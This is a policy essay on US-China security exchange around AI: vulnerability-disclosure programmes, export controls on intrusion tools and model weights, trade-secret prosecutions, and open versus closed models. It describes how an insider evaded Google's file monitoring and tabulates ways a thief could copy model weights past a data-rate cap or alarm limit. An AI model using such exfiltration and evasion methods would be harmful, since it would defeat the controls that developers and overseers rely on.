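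This difference may not be very reassuring to a Chinese hospital. If the NSA knows of a flaw in the hospital's software and keeps it secret, the hospital is exposed however the agency learned of it. American demand for such flaws isn't shrinking either. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report that urges the United States to strengthen its supply of exploits to stay competitive.

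### Partners who answer to a state

MAPP has sent roughly 200 monthly rounds of warnings since 2008, and the public evidence firmly supports one leak by a Chinese member. That is a good record for a programme with about 100 members, but it may omit the most important leaks. DPTech's leak was discovered because the code appeared on an open website and contained Auriemma's packet. If a company quietly passes a warning to its government, Microsoft has nothing to trace unless hackers use the flaw. Even then, Microsoft has to rule out other explanations, as the SharePoint case showed.

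Mei Danowski, who researches China's security industry, said in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) that it was reasonable for Microsoft to choose large, established Chinese firms that were not under sanctions. Other experts in the same article said that Chinese security companies are more willing than others to take part in offensive hacking. But even a firm that wants only to protect its customers has to obey the law, so a company's character matters less than one might expect. Dakota Cary, co-author of *Sleight of hand*, welcomed Microsoft's restrictions because Chinese members "have to respond to incentives from the government".

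Microsoft's rule fits this problem fairly well, since it is based on a member's legal duties and would apply to a company in any country with a similar law. But it doesn't cover informal pressure. Alibaba's suspension suggests that a Chinese company may feel obliged to report even where the law only encourages it, and an American company that depends on government contracts could feel some of that pressure without any reporting law.

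### A government clearinghouse in Washington

In 2026 the United States set up a system more like China's. An executive order of 2 June created a clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle, to handle the growing number of flaws that AI models find. It checks reports, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to the companies that need them. It reports flaws to software makers through CISA's existing system for coordinated disclosure.

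Participation is voluntary, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes. China's two-day duty remains in force. But Gold Eagle gathers unfixed flaws in one place, which Moussouris warned against. Cary and Del Rosso had advised Washington against building a shared database for the same reason. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* reports that the order names the director of the NSA and the Secretary of Defense among the clearinghouse's members. The security company Rapid7 has called for updating the Vulnerabilities Equities Process as part of a wider policy on AI-found flaws.

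American AI companies have also begun telling their government first, though no law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with their cryptographic discoveries in December. A Chinese software maker deciding whether to report an unfixed flaw to an American partner now has reason to ask who else will see it before the fix is ready, much as Microsoft does with its Chinese members.

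## What do export controls forbid?

An American engineer may need the US government's permission to share security knowledge with a Chinese colleague. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or information to another country, and they can apply to conversations as well as shipments. China has its own export controls.

### How an export control works

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, enforces them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

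The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of sensitive items. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* uses the label EAR99 for items that fall under the regulations but aren't on this list. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most buyers without a licence, but not to companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Commerce added Zhipu, now called Z.AI, to the Entity List in January 2025, so an American needs a licence to send it even an unpublished technical manual.

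An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. The colleague's most recent citizenship usually decides the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* give the example of an Indian who becomes a British citizen and is then treated as British. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports* page.

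The regulations don't cover published information, except for some encryption software. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the official online text, unclassified information counts as published when the public can get it, for instance from a library, a public website or an open conference, and pass it on freely. Authors may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, reviewers and conference organisers before it appears, as long as the authors intend to make it public if it is accepted.

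A related exemption covers fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts research as fundamental if the researchers intend to publish it, even if no journal accepts it. The exemption applies to the results, but it doesn't let researchers hand over controlled technology to do the research.

### Intrusion software

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states, including the United States but not China, coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added an entry on intrusion software, which evades a computer's defences to take or change data or to make the machine run someone else's instructions. The entry covered the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

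Each Wassenaar member writes its own rules. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security published draft rules in May 2015, security researchers objected that defenders make and exchange the same things as spyware companies. Someone who reports a serious flaw often explains how to exploit it, and the draft could have required a licence to send that explanation to a foreign software maker. Google warned that it might have to apply for tens of thousands of licences. Congress and universities objected too, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*.

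In 2017 the members excluded from the controls technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both terms cover only exchanges with those responsible for repairing the flaw or dealing with the incident. The United States adopted the new version in October 2021, and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, it took effect in March 2022. For the tools that remain controlled, the bureau created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets people send them to most countries without applying for a licence.

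The terms for China are stricter. eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* lets a private organisation there receive a controlled intrusion tool without a licence if it is a bank, an insurer, a medical institution or the subsidiary of an American company. Other private organisations can receive one without a licence only to repair a flaw or respond to an incident. Chinese government bodies need a licence even for those purposes. The definition of a government body includes any utility or transport operator in which the state holds at least 25 percent of the votes, but it leaves out banks and hospitals, so a state-owned hospital could get a tool without a licence when a state-owned power company couldn't.

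The exception also allows most deemed exports. A Chinese citizen working for a private company in California may study such a tool's source code, but the company would usually need a licence to send that code to a software firm in Beijing.

The table shows how the current exception and the answers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) apply to recipients in China, assuming that nobody involved is on the Entity List or appears to be planning an attack.

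| Defensive act | Licence needed under the intrusion-software rules? |
|---|---|
| Telling a private software maker about a flaw in its product, with exploit code | No |
| Describing attackers' methods, or warning a company that it may have intruders | No |
| Selling a scanner that finds flaws but doesn't exploit them | No |
| Teaching practice attacks in a university course open to the public | No |
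| Training a private company's incident responders with controlled tools | No, unless government officials or their consultants attend |
| Running an attack tool from a US server against a client's network, with permission | No |
| Sending an attack tool to a private software company to improve its general security | Yes |
| Sending the same tool to a government agency | Yes |

Most everyday defensive exchange is therefore legal. Even exploits aren't covered, because the Wassenaar entry never listed them, though separate arms-export rules may cover military ones. Someone can send working attack code to a private Chinese software maker to show a flaw in its product, but may need a licence to send the tool that delivers the code.

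### Controls on model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides limiting chip exports, it put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the control list. That much training would take about four months on 25,000 chips that each do 400 trillion operations a second. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since restricting a model achieves little when a better one is freely available.

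Companies were supposed to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until a November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The American control list now has no entry for model weights. A developer might not need a licence to sell its weights to an ordinary Chinese company, unless the buyer was on the Entity List or planned to put them to military use. Few developers of closed models would want to sell their weights, and the government can quickly impose a licence requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular export now needs a licence.

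Commerce used such a letter in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries, yet applied to foreign nationals of every country. The letter didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

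The larger legal problem was that Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American server, provided they can't download it. The government might answer that access amounts to an export because it allows distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the deemed-export rule still exempts object code, the version a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

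Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a narrower theory that an answer telling someone how to build a controlled attack tool might itself be controlled technology, whatever the status of the model. This theory would fit the government's worry better, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if the developer's filters couldn't stop such answers. A company sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the question unsettled.

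Rozenshtein also says that a control on the weights themselves would hardly affect customers but would apply to foreign employees without permanent residence. A developer might need some of those employees to repair its safeguards. Weight security would also suffer if the engineer who best understood the storage system couldn't legally work on it.

The November 2026 rule controls computing power. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft" among the activities that advanced models could support. The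 rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that only asks an American model questions.

Congress may extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. Any new control on weights might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech and that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

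### China's controls on technology and data

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use and military goods, technologies and services. It treats a Chinese citizen or company that provides a controlled item to a foreigner as an exporter, even if both are in China, so it works much like the American deemed-export rule.

A separate catalogue lists technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added technologies for recommending personalised content and for interacting with AI systems, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The same revision added cryptographic and "information defence" technologies, so a Chinese security company could need a licence to share defensive methods with Americans.

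Data can be harder to share than technology. Companies in China must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, a category defined partly by whether a leak could harm national security. Traffic records from a power company's network might well qualify, and without them a foreign partner would struggle to identify who had attacked the network. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval.

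None of this has stopped Chinese developers from releasing open-weight models, but China's 2021 reporting rules do restrict publishing unfixed software flaws. An American researcher may have good ethical reasons to wait for a fix before publishing, but US export rules don't require it.

### A paper on securing weights

Suppose an engineer at an American AI developer writes a paper on protecting model weights with one-way data links, signed software and a cap on outgoing data. The engineer can post it on a public website without a licence, even though Chinese intelligence officers will be able to read it. The engineer can also lawfully send the draft to a Chinese co-author first if they intend to publish it.

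The exemption covers only what the engineer and co-author intend to publish. If the engineer also sends the co-author an appendix with alarm thresholds that the developer wants to keep private, the export rules apply to the appendix. Sending it might also break trade-secret law.

### A private workshop

If the engineer discusses the same subject at a closed workshop with ten Chinese engineers, repeating what is in the published paper is still lawful. But they will ask questions, and the useful answers probably aren't in the paper.

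Advice about staff vetting or how many people should approve a request probably isn't "technology" as the regulations define it, and most of the rest would be EAR99. The engineer could share both kinds with most private listeners. Sharing details of how to design encryption hardware or advanced AI chips is riskier, because some of that technology is on the control list. If one of the ten works for Z.AI, the engineer would probably need a licence to share unpublished technology with that person, even if it is EAR99.

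Government guests cause a similar problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an American who uses controlled tools and information to train a private partner's security staff in a country such as China. The training needs no licence when only the partner's staff attend, but it needs one if a few local officials join, perhaps with technical consultants, because the controlled material may reach them. Organisers would therefore have to know who was coming and whom each guest worked for, which is difficult when a guest has several employers.

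The workshop would face the same problem in California, because sharing controlled information with a Chinese citizen there can count as a "deemed export". Opening the workshop to anyone interested would solve this, at least for material that everyone is free to pass on. The organisers could also draft a public standard together, since the regulations don't cover information shared for some standards-related activity. The Chinese engineers would also have to follow Chinese law, including its 2021 limits on telling foreigners about unpublished security flaws.

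### A tool that attacks to test

The third case is a program that breaks into a developer's network, avoids its alarms and tries to copy a decoy weight file. A security team would learn more from running it for one night than from reading many papers. The program is probably on the control list because it delivers and controls intrusion software.

An American company would need a licence to send the program to a Chinese AI developer for a general check of its defences, but not to send it to a Chinese bank. It might not need a licence to send the developer the program to help repair a particular flaw, since the exception covers that. It could also run the test from a server in the United States, if the developer agreed to let an American company attack its network.

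The company could also publish the source code. If the program's encryption met some separate conditions, anyone in China, including the Ministry of State Security, could then lawfully download it. The export rules may therefore stop the company from giving a copy to one Chinese defender even though they allow it to publish the code where any attacker can get it.

There are good reasons for the publication exemption. Harvard Law Review connects it to the constitutional protection of free access to information, and a licence can do little to control knowledge that is already public. The exemption suits defences that still work after disclosure, but it works badly for attack tools and unfixed flaws, which a defender would want to share only with chosen recipients. The 2017 exclusions help with flaws that someone is about to repair, but not with general research into weaknesses, unless the researchers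 intend to publish it.

### How doubt deters legal exchange

Wilfully violating the US rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, a far greater loss than missing a lawful workshop. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to say no to a workshop when the rules are unclear, as they often are. DLA Piper (2021) called the licence exception for cybersecurity "complex and limited in many important ways", so even defenders who qualify for it may have to pay a lawyer to find out.

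In 2015, Hewlett-Packard, which then ran the Zero Day Initiative, withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the Wassenaar rules was difficult to comply with. The contest paid researchers to demonstrate flaws so that the makers could fix them. This was before the 2017 exclusions, which would have made the decision easier.

The June order created new doubt about what the controls forbid. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days earlier the White House had chosen voluntary reviews of new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. A company that had read every published rule would have had little reason to expect the letter. Such letters are confidential, so other companies can't normally learn from them where the limits are, though Bloomberg obtained this one. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing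 and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging the risks of frontier models, which leaves the government to rely on emergency controls and private pressure.

The effects spread to companies that had received no letter. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A company that follows this advice might exclude a Chinese engineer from a security project that no rule forbids. Nobody has counted how often this happens, and commercial secrecy or fear of spies would have stopped some of these exchanges anyway.

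## Do trade-secret prosecutions discourage legitimate exchange?

An engineer who follows every export rule can still go to prison for giving away an employer's trade secrets. US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. An AI developer's alarm thresholds would probably qualify, and the design of its storage for model weights might too. Critics say US prosecutions of people with ties to China have made scientists afraid of lawful contacts.

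### Theft for a company and theft for a state

A 1996 law created two crimes, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. According to the US Code's *Economic espionage*, both cover the same acts, such as stealing a secret, copying or sending it without permission, or buying it knowing it was stolen. The crimes differ mostly in what the offender intended.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
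|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will happen | Prosecutors needn't prove any |
| Longest sentence per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

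A "body" here means any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, according to *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes California. This could include a Chinese state university, but normally not a private startup in Shanghai.

A developer may share its own trade secrets, so trade-secret law doesn't threaten exchanges that the developer has approved. The risk falls on employees who act alone. Suppose an engineer, without asking anyone, gives a Chinese state university a confidential method for detecting weight theft, in the hope of making both countries safer. Prosecutors might struggle to prove theft of trade secrets, because they would have to show that the engineer intended someone to profit and knew that the developer would suffer. Economic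 espionage, the more serious charge, may be easier to prove, because prosecutors could rely on the engineer's knowledge that a state body would benefit.

### What Linwei Ding took

The best-known AI case involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google on software for the data centres that train large models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding started copying confidential documents in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In just under a year he took more than 1,000 files on Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

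Weeks after the first upload, a Beijing startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He circulated a document there with the claim that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

Google logged file transfers and compared where employees logged in with where they swiped their badges. Ding had a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China. Google did not detect him until December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his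 home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

To bring the case, the Justice Department published this account of Google's monitoring, including the method used to evade it. Google has presumably closed that gap since, but a public trial can still reveal more about a company's defences than its engineers would be allowed to share at a workshop.

### Conviction and partial acquittal

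Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports the defence's main argument, that Google hadn't protected the documents well enough for them to be trade secrets. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. His lawyers also said he had never used the files or tried to sell them. In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

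The judge, Vince Chhabria, had already rejected an argument that a foreign government must sponsor or coordinate the theft. Prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese state. Their evidence of this came from late 2023, when Ding was citing national AI policy to investors, applying to a government talent programme in Shanghai and planning to sell services to state bodies. But the thefts they had presented to the jury ended in spring 2023.

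Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes a June hearing at which Judge Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned to work with state bodies all along, and pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury this download was a theft.

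In August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and let the seven theft convictions stand. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

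On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay just under $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

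The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the startup programme that had invested in it, and three linked companies. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

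If the acquittal survives the appeal, prosecutors will find it harder to treat a private Chinese company as an arm of the state merely because it follows national policy and hopes for government customers. That would reassure American researchers who work with private Chinese laboratories, but it wouldn't help those who work with state universities.

### Other cases of 2025 and 2026

Some AI trade-secret cases involve no foreign country. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). The FBI opened a criminal investigation. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, prosecutors would have to prove that Li intended to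 help OpenAI and knew that this would harm xAI.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and the judge dismissed that suit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes the judge's concern that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". This is a useful precedent for legitimate exchange, since engineers at a workshop ask each other much the same questions. But it was a civil case between two American companies, and a prosecutor might see the same question differently when a Chinese laboratory asks it.

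The case closest to security research dates from February 2026, when prosecutors accused three Silicon Valley engineers of taking secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies, and of moving confidential data to places that included Iran. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that after Google revoked one engineer's access, she and her husband photographed hundreds of screens. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent this, because a security design, unlike a frontier model, fits in a few photographs. Prosecutors charged the three with theft and obstruction, but not economic espionage, despite the alleged link to Iran.

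Espionage charges are hard to prove even against a state-owned company. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes the first economic espionage prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise, the Pangang Group, over DuPont's method for making a white pigment. The Justice Department dropped the charges mid-trial and can't bring them again. But prosecutors don't need the espionage charge to win a long sentence. An engineer who stole American missile-detection technology received 46 months, almost four times as long as Ding, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

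### The China Initiative

The claim of a chilling effect predates all of these cases. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Many of the academics prosecuted under it were accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from the American agencies that paid for their research, not of theft. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by December 2021, and only about a quarter of them included charges of trade-secret theft or economic espionage.

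The American Institute of Physics reported that the department considered such concealment part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even when nobody stole anything. Critics replied that prosecutors were going after people who had at worst made minor administrative mistakes.

Several cases against academics collapsed. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first to go to trial. The jury couldn't agree, and in 2021 the judge acquitted him because there was no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA, which funded his work. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the FBI admitted watching Hu for two years after he refused to spy for the United States. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 over what he had told the Department of Energy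 about his Chinese affiliations. They dropped the case a year later, after department officials said he hadn't been required to disclose them.

The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its head of national security said he had found no racial bias in the cases, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. That suspicion continued after the programme ended. In April 2025 Chhabria said of the Ding case that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought it if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go ahead, and later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

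### What the studies measured

The most cited evidence of a chilling effect is *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a PNAS survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Some 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and about 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them.

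These figures probably overstate the lasting effect. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, around the time the initiative ended, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. Scientists who think about leaving may also never do so. But Xie and colleagues also traced scientists' moves through the addresses on their papers and found a steady rise in returns to China.

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigating grant holders' undisclosed foreign ties. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024, PNAS) followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compared the output of those who had worked with colleagues in China with the output of those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when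 Jia and colleagues took citations into account. The drop was larger in fields that had received more NIH money and had more collaboration with China.

This comparison is stronger evidence than a survey because both groups had foreign partners and faced the same general trends. The pandemic complicates it, since China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, but travel restrictions alone can't easily explain the pattern across fields.

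AI researchers seem less ready to leave. A 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, looked at 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there. High salaries may have outweighed any fear of prosecution. The study is also weaker evidence about exchange than about emigration, because a researcher can stay in the United States and still stop corresponding with colleagues in China.

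None of these studies examined security research. They mostly measured the effect of grant investigations, which concern what a scientist discloses to a funder. A security engineer at a private AI developer may never apply for a federal grant, so the effect on that engineer could be smaller. It could also be larger, because the useful parts of security work are more likely to be trade secrets than the contents of a biology paper are. In the clearest known case of security researchers cancelling legitimate work, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from the Tokyo hacking contest in 2015 because of export rules, not fear of a trade-secret prosecution.

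### Limits on Chinese researchers

Chinese researchers also face pressure from their own government. In February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. In March, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

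Chinese law gives officials wide discretion. Under the state-secrets law, people whose jobs involve state secrets need approval to travel abroad, and some restrictions continue for a time after they leave. A 2024 revision added rules on "work secrets", information that isn't a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. The counter-espionage law, which the government broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" without defining the phrase. An engineer who wants to describe an attack on a Chinese power company to an American colleague can't easily tell whether the law allows it.

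Since 2023, China's Ministry of State Security has also used a public social media account to urge citizens to report suspected spies. In 2024 it warned students with access to sensitive research that foreign agents pose as scholars and consultants. An American who contacts a Chinese student about network security would closely match that description.

The two countries' restrictions reinforce each other. If American prosecutions make Chinese officials fear arrests, the officials discourage travel and question those who return. An American who knows about the questioning has to assume that anything said to a Chinese visitor may reach the Chinese government. That knowledge could also make a prosecution easier, because someone who leaks an employer's secret to such a visitor would find it harder to deny knowing that a foreign government would benefit.

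### The case for prosecution

The strongest reason to prosecute is that thefts do happen. Ding took files from Google for nearly a year and lied to its investigator. His theft verdicts stood after the espionage verdicts were overturned. If such thefts went unpunished, companies would have to rely more on excluding people. They might stop hiring Chinese engineers for sensitive work or refuse to meet Chinese laboratories, which would harm far more people than a few prosecutions.

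Clear enforcement could also make lawful exchange safer. If prosecutors consistently charged people who secretly copied files but not those who discussed published work, researchers would know which conduct risked prosecution. The xAI ruling and Chhabria's acquittal both help to clarify this distinction, and Ding's conduct is obviously different from an approved talk on weight storage.

However, researchers have to consider the investigation as well as the verdict. Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts came 18 months after prosecutors added them, and the appeal is still open. Chen and Hu had stolen nothing, but Chen spent a year under indictment for conduct the government later decided was not wrong, and Hu lost his university post before the judge cleared him. A careful security engineer could conclude from their cases that even lawful contact with China might lead to years of legal trouble.

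Written approval from the employer would remove much of the trade-secret risk. If it named the topics and documents that staff may discuss, an engineer could later show that the company had agreed. But the employer's lawyers would have to sign it, and they have the same reasons for caution as they do under the export rules.

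## Do developers that publish their weights need weight security?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so guarding the file makes no sense. The developer also gives up trade-secret protection, which covers only what the owner keeps secret. Research on weight security therefore seems to help only developers that keep their weights private, most of which are American. An engineer at a Chinese developer that publishes its weights could reasonably see a proposal from American engineers for a joint project on weight security as a request to help protect an American lead.

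### Open and closed models in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the most capable open-weight model was Chinese. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and put the weights on the download site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also have open weights. Alibaba released many earlier Qwen models but kept the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, private.

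American developers also differ on whether to publish weights. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. OpenAI and Google offer open models, gpt-oss and Gemma 4, but keep their strongest ones closed. Anthropic has never released a model's weights.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that had scored as high on an index of benchmarks. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, this was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Kimi's weights did. By 3 December the gap had reached 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

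| What the estimate compares | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open model, general ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Best American open model (Ergo), general ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| Best open models, general ability, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Best open model (GLM-5.3), cyber ability, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

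The cyber estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may have narrowed since. British and American government tests found the previous model, Kimi K3, well behind the leading American models in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

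The measured gap between open and closed models depends a good deal on the test. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, another index ranked it behind only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Three months is therefore probably at the low end.

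### What a thief gains when a free model is close behind

Someone who steals a closed model gains only its advantage over the best model they could already use. For a criminal group, that is usually the best open-weight model. A rival state may have a better model from its own laboratories, possibly an unreleased one, and would then gain less. If open models stay three months behind, a thief who copies a new frontier model has it for about three months before everyone can download an equally good one. After that, the theft no longer saves the thief the cost of training.

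Copying the weights also takes time. In an earlier example, a hardware cap limited copying of a two-terabyte model to 10 gigabytes a day. The table shows how much of the model's lead would remain when the thief finished, if copying began on the day of release. It assumes a lead of 93 days in general ability, which is Raschka's figure, and 200 days in cyber ability, which is about the middle of Epoch AI's range.

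| How the thief copies the weights | Time needed | General lead left | Cyber lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth from each of five sites | 40 days | 53 days | 160 days |
| Compressed to a quarter of their size | 50 days | 43 days | 150 days |
| Uncompressed, at the full 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | None | None |
| Uncompressed, staying below a known alarm limit | 408 days | None | None |

A cap therefore only has to delay the theft for longer than the lead lasts, which is easier when the lead is short. In the third row, the thief would finish 107 days after a free model of the same general ability became available. This strengthens the case for publishing the cap's design, because even a thief who understood it perfectly would gain little.

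For some attacks, the free models are already good enough that a criminal has no reason to break into Anthropic for a better one. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

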